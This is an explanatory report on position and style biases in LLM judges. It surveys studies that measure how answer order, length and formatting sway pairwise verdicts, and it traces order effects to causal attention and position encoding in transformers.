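# Position and style biases in LLM judges: where they come from and how they distort preference evaluations

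## What is an LLM judge, and when is its preference a bias?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting which words come next. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores or compares texts, usually the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, grade benchmark answers and label data for training new models. The judge reads a question with one or more answers and returns a verdict: a score, a yes or no, or the name of the better answer. Ideally the verdict would depend only on the quality of the answers, but it can also shift with their order (position bias) and with their length and formatting (style bias, best known in the form of length bias). A judge may also rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants (self-preference).

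Researchers turned to LLM judges because human raters were slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics were crude. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. This is of little use for a request like a travel blog post about Hawaii, since two good posts may have few words in common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for using a strong model instead. It compared LLM verdicts with human ones on MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

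In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that an LLM judge was the most common way to decide whether an answer was correct, used in 26 papers (39%). Sixty-one of the papers used some kind of automated judge, counting word-overlap metrics, but only 14 of those validated it against human judgements.

### Formats

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. A minimal prompt might be:

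> Below are a question and two answers. Question: … Answer A: … Answer B: … Which answer is better? Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Some prompts don't allow a tie. Others split it into two verdicts, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this variant, in which the judge can mark both answers as good or both as bad. Counting the verdicts gives a model's win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers win against an opponent's. The drawback is that the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Thirty models make 435 pairings, so each question takes 435 calls to the judge, or 870 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

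Pointwise judging shows the judge one answer and asks for a score, say from 1 to 10, or a yes or no. It scales better than pairwise judging, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers and that absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. Candidate order can't bias a judge that sees only one answer, but length and formatting still can. Both pointwise and pairwise prompts can include a reference answer, which moves the judge's task from rating quality towards checking for a match with the reference.

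A judge can also rank a list of three or more answers, or name only the best one. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked judges to pick the best of three answers, and reordered each list so that every answer appeared in each position exactly once. This takes three calls per list, while trying every order would take six.

### How a judge is made

An instruction-tuned model starts as a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like, partly using preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labeled with the one that a human or another model preferred. Zheng and colleagues compare LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model, with Vicuna-13B, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations. When asked how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA produced a repetitive list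 about the money supply, while Vicuna gave three worked examples. Yet the LLaMA models were competitive on conventional benchmarks. Much of what makes an answer look good to a reader is therefore learned after pretraining, which is one reason to ask at which training stage a judge acquires its preferences.

The quickest way to turn an instruction-tuned model into a judge is to write a prompt. The alternative is to train it further. Prometheus 2 and PandaLM, for instance, were trained specifically to evaluate text. Another variant, the reward model, learns from preference data to give answers numerical scores, which developers then use to train other models. They usually fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the log-odds that a rater preferred one answer to the other. Gu and colleagues count reward models among LLM judges, and this report does too. The "underlying model"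 of a judge is the model that receives the prompt or, for a judge with further training, the model that training started from.

A judge could acquire a preference at any of these stages. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, traces judges' biases to the large bodies of text the models were trained on, while *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) conjectures that a model trained to write fluent, wordy answers comes to favour them as a judge. Neither claim establishes how much of its bias a judge inherits and how much it picks up later.

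### Noise, legitimate preference and bias

An LLM usually samples its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. This variation is noise, and repeating the judgment reduces it. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), a paper on shortening prompts, GPT-5.4-mini grades each answer against a reference three times, and the majority verdict counts. This protects against a stray verdict but not against a tendency to favor certain answers that is present in all three calls.

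Shi and colleagues measure noise directly with a metric they call repetition stability. For each prompt, they divide the count of the most frequent verdict by the number of repeats, then average over prompts. A perfectly stable judge scores 1. Even a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75 with three repeats and two options, which was their set-up on MT-bench.

Random errors (noise) and systematic errors (bias) in a judge affect an evaluation differently. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show this formally in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, for methods that estimate how sure a model is of its answer. Researchers rank these methods by how well their estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones, and an automated judge often decides which answers are correct. If the judge's errors are independent of the estimates, they make the methods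 harder to distinguish and at worst pull every method towards the score of a random guess, but they give no method an advantage. If the errors correlate with the estimates, for example because both depend on answer length, some methods look better than they are and others worse, and more data will not correct this. Similarly, when a judge compares two chatbots, random errors make them harder to tell apart, while a bias towards long answers favours the wordier model.

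A systematic preference for longer answers is not necessarily a bias, since an answer may be longer because it contains a step the reader needed. In *Judging the Judges* (a separate paper from Shi and colleagues', despite the title), Soumik (2026) built 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was the longer one cut off partway. The longer answer is the correct choice in these pairs, and five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta chose it in 88% to 100% of cases.

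What counts as quality also depends on what the evaluation is for. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* instructed its human annotators to accept paraphrase, reordering and differences in length, and to ignore grammar and style as long as the core meaning was right. Under those rules, any effect of style on the verdict is an error. But style is a large part of quality when someone is choosing a chatbot to write newsletters. So a bias, in this report, is a systematic effect of some feature on the verdict beyond what that feature adds to quality by the evaluation's own standard.

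### A simple choice model

The distinction is easier to keep hold of in a small model of pairwise choice. If p is the probability that the judge picks the first-shown answer, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the model is:

**log-odds of picking the first-shown answer = (q₁ − q₂) + b + s(x₁ − x₂)**

Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the first and second answers, and b is the judge's lean towards the first position. The style feature x is either length or a marker for bullet points (1 if the answer has them, 0 if not), and s is the weight the judge gives this feature beyond quality. An unbiased judge has b = 0 and s = 0. It may still choose long answers most of the time, because q already includes whatever length contributes to quality.

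If b = 0.4, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers in the same style about 60% of the time, and an answer that is worse by 0.4 wins half its comparisons if it always goes first. If b = 0 and s = 1.5, an answer with bullet points beats an equally good one without them about 82% of the time.

When the two answers swap places, the quality and style terms change sign but b stays the same. Half the sum of the log-odds from the two orders is therefore b, and half their difference is (q₁ − q₂) + s(x₁ − x₂). This lets a researcher measure the position lean without knowing anything about quality. Swapping doesn't separate style from quality, because both terms change sign together, so separating them requires some outside information about q.

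The model simplifies by ignoring ties, treating quality as a single number, and assuming the same b for every pair. Shi and colleagues found that the same judge can lean in opposite directions on different tasks, so b is better treated as specific to both the judge and the kind of task. Self-preference can be included as another x, which measures how much an answer resembles the judge's own writing.

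### Changing only the irrelevant feature

One way to test for bias is to change only the feature that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. This is easy for position, because swapping two answers does not change their content. The standard measure is position consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the swap.

Position consistency is a convenient measure, but it reflects the quality gap between the answers and the randomness of the judge's verdicts as well as any position lean. Suppose b = 1 and the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent draws from the choice model. The judge is then consistent on 39% of pairs of equal merit and 87% of pairs where one answer is better by 3, even though its lean is the same. A judge with no lean would be consistent on 50% and 91%. Consistency figures therefore cannot be compared across datasets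 without some idea of the quality gap in each. An inconsistent verdict doesn't prove a lean either, since a judge that chooses at random is inconsistent half the time.

Consistency also doesn't show which position the judge favors. Shi and colleagues add a measure called preference fairness. It compares the pairs on which the judge chose the first position both times with those on which it chose the second both times, and rescales the difference to run from −1 (always the first) through 0 (no net lean) to 1 (always the second).

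A more general measure is the signed bias score, which Soumik defines as:

**P(prefers target) − P(prefers other)**

The target is whichever answer has the feature under test, such as the one shown first, the longer one or the one in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold text and lists). The score runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that always calls a tie scores 0. A judge that picks the target in 60% of cases, the other answer in 10% and a tie in the rest scores +0.5. A judge that picks the target in 75% of cases and never calls a tie also scores +0.5, so reporting ties as well helps to distinguish the two.

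The score's reliability depends on how the pairs are constructed. For example, Soumik built four sets of 50 pairs for which "tie" was meant to be the correct verdict. In the original style set, the markdown answer always came first. The log-odds of choosing it were therefore s + b, where s is the judge's preference for markdown and b is its preference for the first position, and no amount of such data could separate the two. Soumik later added mirrored pairs with the plain answer first, where the log-odds of choosing markdown are s − b, and averaged the results from the two orders.

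The position set has a different weakness, which is that its two answers are identical. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called identical answers a tie but often changed their verdict when the order of two similar, separately generated answers was swapped. A score near zero on identical pairs is therefore weak evidence about how a judge treats pairs that are only similar.

Editing an answer's length or formatting may also change its quality. Soumik's length set pairs an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long and treats a tie as the unbiased verdict. But a reader who finds padding tiresome would call the expanded version worse, and by that standard a judge that declares a tie already favors length too much. Headings and lists, on the other hand, may make an answer easier to use, so a judge that prefers Markdown may not be biased. Finding out whether an edit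 changed an answer's quality requires asking readers.

### Comparing the judge with people

The other usual test treats human judgements as the measure of quality and checks whether the judge's departures from them follow the suspect feature. Soumik applied this test to 30 of the markdown pairs. Two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, in 53%. With only 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way, so the gap is convincing for a judge at 97% but much less so for one at 73%.

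Human judgements have biases too. Suppose that, in the choice model, human raters give style a weight h beyond its contribution to quality. Comparing the judge with them then recovers s − h instead of s. If the judge has learned the raters' taste for long answers exactly, the comparison shows no bias, however strong that taste is. Zheng and colleagues note that position effects also occur in human decisions. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers, and reported a bias in how the evaluations treated factual errors. The two tests fail in different ways, so a result that holds under both deserves more trust than a result from only one.

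Many papers report only an overall agreement rate, which does not test for bias. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, the majority of three annotators agreed with the judge on 83 of 100 verdicts. The other 17 could be scattered at random or could all be long answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and the rate would be the same. Similarly, in Ilia and Aziz's question-answering experiments, a judge's accuracy only roughly predicted how much its errors distorted the evaluation built on it.

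In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues checked an LLM judge for accuracy but do not appear to have tested it for bias. Their method detects arbitrary false answers by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much their meanings vary. To score the method, they gave GPT-4 each question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same, yes or no. They checked these verdicts by hand against human judgement and found GPT-4 the best of the options they considered. The main text reports no measurement of position or style bias, and the supplement's contents list mentions no test of order, length or formatting. The format left little room for position bias, since GPT-4 was not choosing between rival answers, and the answers under test were single sentences.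 The paper is fair evidence that GPT-4 could match short answers to a reference, but not evidence about position or style bias.

Santilli and colleagues later tested a prompted judge of this type for length bias, using 450 answers with four human annotators each. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with individual annotators was 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 among the annotators. Its verdicts had almost no correlation with answer length, while one common word-overlap metric had a correlation of −0.7. However, these were factual questions with a single right answer, whereas a judge choosing the better of two essays has no reference to check them against.

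## How strongly does the order of the answers sway a judge?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made an early measurement of position bias by showing three judges each pair of answers in both orders. They sampled two GPT-3.5 answers to each of the 80 opening questions in MT-bench, and the two were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. They recorded how often each judge chose the same answer both times and, when it didn't, which position it favored.

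| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first | Favored the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The small remainders are outputs in the wrong format. All three judges leaned towards the first answer. Even GPT-4 changed its verdict on about a third of the pairs, although with only 80 pairs that figure could be off by 10 percentage points either way. After the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 was consistent on 56.2% of pairs and leaned towards the second answer instead, so its original lean was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A".

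### Inconsistent judges that don't lean

In this test the inconsistent judges also leaned heavily to one side, but the two need not go together. Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs in both orders and never call a tie:

| | Same answer both times | First position both times | Second position both times | Consistency | Share of verdicts for the first-shown answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
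| Judge Y | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 60% |

Judge X may choose at random on the hard pairs, or it may favour the first answer on coding questions and the second on essays. Either way, its flips cancel out in the average. Always putting one chatbot's answers first would raise that chatbot's win rate by 10 points under Judge Y, compared with a balanced order, but would not change it under Judge X.

Shi and colleagues introduced preference fairness to measure the direction of position bias. Let P be the number of pairs on which the verdicts favor the first position and R the number on which they favor the second. The raw score is R × R/(R + P) − P × P/(R + P), which simplifies to R − P. Rescaling it to run from −1 to 1 amounts to dividing by the number of pairs. Judge X therefore scores 0 and Judge Y −0.20. On the same scale, the 2023 results are −0.25 for GPT-4 and −0.75 for Claude-v1.

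### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On MT-bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks, they compared answers from 10 models with a human-written solution. The two benchmarks cover 22 kinds of task, and each judge gave 7,040 verdicts, or 105,600 in all. Seven more open models in an appendix would account for the higher total of over 150,000 in the abstract.

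The table shows a selection. Positive fairness means a lean towards the second answer.

| Judge | MT-bench consistency | MT-bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
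| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A good result on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict a good result on the other. Llama-4-Scout seems to judge reasonably well on MT-bench, but on DevBench it chose whichever solution came second, in both orders, on nearly nine pairs out of ten. GPT-4 had almost no preference for either position on MT-bench but a moderate preference for the first answer on DevBench. Within MT-bench, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on coding questions and less consistent on other tasks.

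The researchers then looked for what predicted consistency and fairness using stepwise regression, which adds and drops variables according to how much they improve the fit. The type of task, the judge and the model that wrote the answer all mattered. Answer length helped predict fairness, but dropping it barely changed the fit. Long prompts therefore don't seem to be the main problem, at least at the lengths these benchmarks use.

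Judges with similar averages also disagreed about individual pairs, but on more than half of the MT-bench comparisons, at least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict. The pairs they disagreed on tended to be those where the order of the answers mattered.

### The quality gap

Shi and colleagues conclude that order matters most when two answers are close in quality, as the choice model predicts. This would help explain why GPT-4 was only 65% consistent on the near-identical pairs tested in 2023 but 82% consistent in this study, where most pairs compared answers from different models.

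Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They measure the quality gap by how far a model's win rate is from 50%, and they count an inconsistent pair of verdicts as half a win for each side. If w is the share of pairs that the model wins in both orders and l the share that it loses in both, the gap is |w − l|/2, which is at most half the consistency rate, w + l. A gap of 0.4, for example, is possible only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of pairs. Some of the relationship between gap and consistency would therefore appear even if quality had no effect on order sensitivity.

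*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides better evidence from a larger audit. It tested judges on MT-bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items whose labels reflect objective correctness, and measured the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. The flip rate rose from 12.7% on MT-bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench for GPT-4o-mini, and from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. These two judges agreed with only about two-thirds of the JudgeBench labels. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with about 96%, and their flip rates fell to around 2% on JudgeBench. Order seems to matter more when a particular judge can't detect the difference between the answers. A pair with one right and one wrong answer is close to a tie for a judge that can't check the reasoning, even if other judges find it easy.

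### The 2026 audit, judge by judge

The audit collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, in tests of agreement, repeatability and bias. The researchers measured position bias on MT-bench as |P(first wins) − 0.5|, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 0.5. They measured flip rates for 17 of the judges.

| Judge | Lean, MT-bench | Flip rate, MT-bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
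|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
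| GPT-4o | 0.045 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.050 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.058 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

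A judge's maker and release date don't reliably predict how much it leans. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the smallest lean in the table, while Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash has the second largest. GPT-5.4 leans more than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older.

The lean should be interpreted with some caution. Without ties, it cannot exceed half the flip rate. For example, Judge Y from earlier flips on 20% of pairs, always towards the first answer, and has a lean of 0.10. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit, including Qwen 3 8B. Ties are one possible explanation. If a tie counts as a comparison that the first answer did not win, an even-handed judge that calls a tie on 20% of pairs also gets a lean of 0.10. Another possible explanation is that the lean and the flip rate come from separate runs. The lean is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show which position a judge favors. The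 flip rates are easier to interpret, and they also rank Qwen 3 8B last on MT-bench.

The same audit checked for length bias by correlating the difference in length between answers with the verdict. The highest correlation among the judges was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias has become small under an ordinary pairwise prompt, but they warn against extending the result to other prompts and tasks. The correlation also does not control for quality. If the longer answers in a dataset happen to be worse, a judge that favors longer answers can still show a correlation near zero.

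### How much is noise?

A verdict can also change after a swap because the judge's choices vary randomly from run to run. Shi and colleagues measured this by giving each judge the same prompt three times for a sample of the pairs, with the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) at 1. Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85. A coin toss would score 0.75, or 0.63 where ties were allowed, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of which benchmark allowed them. With three repeats, the chance that two verdicts on the same prompt differ through noise alone is roughly 2 × (1 − stability). GPT-4's stability on MT-bench was 0.97, which implies about 6% disagreement from noise, compared with 18% when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o's stability rounds to 1.00, so nearly all of its 24% inconsistency must come from order.

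Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured noise in two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, by running 50 pairwise trials per question with each. The study used only 29 questions, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for their question. The rate varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but one question reached 56%. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the averages to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

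The study's evidence on position is much less clear. Answer A won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan reads the first figure as a lean towards the first position. But answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may have been favoring its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Yagubyan also describes the order as random across trials in one place and A as the answer shown first in another. If A refers to the same answer wherever it appeared, and the order was random, position cannot explain a majority for A, and some of the 13.6% would be an effect of order rather than chance.

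Two judges in the 2026 audit closely resemble the hypothetical Judge X and Judge Y. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flipped on almost the same share of MT-bench pairs, 18.1% and 18.9%, but had leans of 0.020 and 0.192. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement between repeated runs, Qwen scored 0.992, the best of the 17 judges, and MiniMax scored 0.888, the worst. MiniMax's flips therefore probably include a good deal of noise, while Qwen gives nearly the same verdicts every time, so its flips must come from the order. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high repeatability and strong bias the "consistency–bias paradox". A developer who only reruns the judge will miss the bias.

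### A judge that usually picks the second answer

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) report the largest order effect in a recent judge. They drew 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset in which people rated 16 systems' summaries of the same articles. Three judges compared every pair in both orders at temperature 0. The prompt allowed ties and asked for only a single letter.

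| Judge | Order-sensitive pairs, out of 1,000 | First position both times | Second position both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 79% of pairs, so the order alone determined most of its verdicts. It chose whichever summary came first on exactly one pair.

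Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's lean separately from the quality of the summaries. Converted to the choice model, their estimates are b = −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ignoring ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the first of two equally good summaries about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 45%.

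Yet the 2026 audit found that the same Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on only 12.3% of MT-bench pairs. The two studies differ in several ways. Summaries of one article resemble each other more than two chatbots' replies to an open question, and the summary prompt also contains the article. The one-letter format prevents the judge from comparing the summaries in writing before it answers, whereas the audit's records include written reasoning from the judges. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown. The direction of the bias has some precedent, since all four Claude models in the main set that Shi and colleagues tested leaned towards the second answer on both benchmarks, though Claude-3.5-Sonnet barely did on MT-bench.

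### Why one study found almost no position bias

Soumik measured position bias in five judges in 2026 and found a signed bias score of at most 0.04. He calls the effect negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning has largely removed it. This seems to contradict the findings above. Three of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, were also in the larger audit, where they flipped on 12.2%, 7.4% and 7.7% of MT-bench pairs, respectively.

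The difference arises because Soumik used identical answers, for which a tie is the correct verdict. A judge can recognize two copies of the same text and call a tie without weighing their merits, in which case the test doesn't reveal any position bias the judge has.

The model in *BayesJudge* shows how large this effect can be. It gives each verdict a weight: e^(θ + β) for the first answer, e^τ for a tie and e^(−θ − β) for the second. Here θ is the first answer's advantage in quality, β is the judge's lean towards the first position and τ is the pull towards a tie. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. Take a judge with a strong lean, β = 1, and two answers of equal quality, θ = 0:

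| | First | Tie | Second | Signed bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers (τ = 5) | 1.8% | 98.0% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Different answers of equal quality (τ = 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.58 |

The lean is the same in both rows, but the first would count as negligible on Soumik's test.

The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested changed their verdicts on 35% to 75% of similar pairs but never on identical ones. Soumik's literature review cites a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges always answered "A" on pairwise tasks.

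The best recent judges may still have improved. In the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 3.8% of MT-bench pairs when the answers were swapped, against 35% for GPT-4 in 2023. But each 2023 pair consisted of two answers from the same model, GPT-3.5, while most of the audit's pairs were less closely matched, so the comparison exaggerates the progress by an unknown amount. Rerunning the 2023 pairs with current judges would be an easy way to measure the real change.

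### Lists of three or more

Researchers have studied position bias much less in lists than in pairs. Shi and colleagues tested four judges on three lists, each with three models' answers to the MT-bench questions. Each judge saw the answers in three orders and could decline to name a best one. It counted as consistent if it picked the same answer in all three orders.

| Judge | Consistency, pairs | Consistency, lists of three |
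|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Some of the drop occurs because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. A judge that picks an answer at random would be consistent on 50% of pairs but only 11% of lists. A judge that picks its preferred answer 90% of the time, regardless of order, would be consistent on 82% of pairs and 73% of lists without being any more sensitive to position. The drops for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-pro are within this range, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's is a little larger. GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop is too large to explain this way, and the model also gave unusable output 12% of the time, so this weaker judge apparently does struggle with a longer list.

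The direction of the bias is harder to determine. Three of the four judges had positive fairness scores on lists, between 0.17 and 0.33. A positive score would normally indicate a preference for later answers, but this measure counts both the second and third positions as "later", so a judge with no preference could also score above zero. These data do not cover full rankings of longer lists, where judges might behave differently.

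### Are reasoning models less affected?

A reasoning model works through a problem in a separate stretch of text before it answers. There is little evidence that this helps a judge compare two answers on their merits.

In the main set of 15 judges, o1-mini is the clearest example of a judge whose inconsistency may come mostly from noise rather than order. It was consistent on 76% of MT-bench pairs and 84% of DevBench pairs, about the same as GPT-4o and below Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. Its fairness scores were close to zero, at −0.04 and −0.07. It was also fairly noisy, with a stability of 0.90 on MT-bench and 0.93 on DevBench. By the rough calculation used earlier, noise alone would produce disagreement on about 20% and 14% of pairs, compared with the 24% and 16% observed when the answers were swapped. This would be encouraging for reasoning models, but it rests on one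 judge and a small sample of repeated prompts. Mistral-Small-24B, an ordinary model from the appendix, shows a similar pattern on MT-bench.

The 2026 audit is a limited test of whether built-in reasoning reduces a judge's lean, because Norman and colleagues restricted reasoning to keep the judges comparable. They predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would all have leans below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. But the researchers had turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 and capped it at 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they say the results do not describe these models with reasoning on. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the 128-token allowance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had none, so the large difference in their leans could come from the models themselves or from the reasoning.

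Asking an ordinary model to explain itself before giving a verdict is a related but weaker intervention. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, with and without asking for an explanation first, and scored the combined verdict against human preferences. On MT-bench, explaining first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at picking the better answer from 63.0% to 76.2%. This gain doesn't isolate the effect on position bias, since an explanation may simply make the judge better at assessing quality.

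Wang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B suggest that order can hide a judge's ability to detect differences in quality. With explanations, the model's most likely verdicts were right 51.5% of the time. A judge that chose the same position in both orders, and so always ended with a tie, would score 50%. When the researchers instead averaged the probabilities behind the verdicts, accuracy rose to 73.5%. This is what one would expect if position often determined the most likely verdict while quality still affected the probabilities. A direct test of reasoning's effect would run one judge on the same close pairs with reasoning on and off, in both orders, and repeat each prompt enough times to subtract the noise.

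## Why does order matter to a language model?

Almost every current LLM is a transformer, a neural network that splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these vectors. Most operations in a layer process each token separately, and the token's position doesn't affect the result. The exception is attention, which updates a token's vector using information from other tokens. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace position bias to two parts of this mechanism, causal attention and position encoding.

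### What changes when two answers swap places

Attention updates token i by taking a weighted average over tokens. The weight of token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the layer computes from the two tokens and d is their dimension. Under causal attention, the average includes only token i and the tokens before it, so a model learning to predict the next token can't use the text it is supposed to predict.

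In a judging prompt, the model can use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Of the two answers, only the second can therefore have vectors that already contain a comparison between them. Swapping the answers changes which one is compared with the other in this way, so the model bases its verdict on different vectors even though neither text has changed.

Position encoding gives the model each token's position. The most popular kind, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. The attention weight tends to fall with distance, which favors the answer nearest the verdict.

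### Why early text gains influence with depth

Causal attention has the opposite tendency. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a network made only of causal attention layers, every token's dependence on the first token approaches 100% as layers are added. In a small example that shows why, the first answer, the second answer and the verdict are single tokens, and each spreads its attention equally over every token it can attend to. The table gives the share of the verdict's information that comes from each token.

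| Network | First answer | Second answer | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 layers | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 layers | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 layers, half of each vector carried over | 45.3% | 25.1% | 29.6% |

From the second layer on, the model's representation of the second answer includes information from the first, so the first answer affects the verdict both directly and through the second. In a real prompt, the first token belongs to the instructions, so neither answer would dominate in the limit as the number of layers grows. But the theorem's upper bound on a token's share shrinks faster with depth for later tokens, which still suggests an advantage for the earlier answer.

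Wu and colleagues also work out how this interacts with position encoding. In the simplest case, the model subtracts m from a token's attention score for each token of distance. Influence then peaks at a distance of about t / (eᵐ − 1), where t is the number of layers. With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back in a 10-layer model and 285 back in a 30-layer model. Adding layers therefore shifts the peak toward earlier text, while increasing m shifts it toward recent text.

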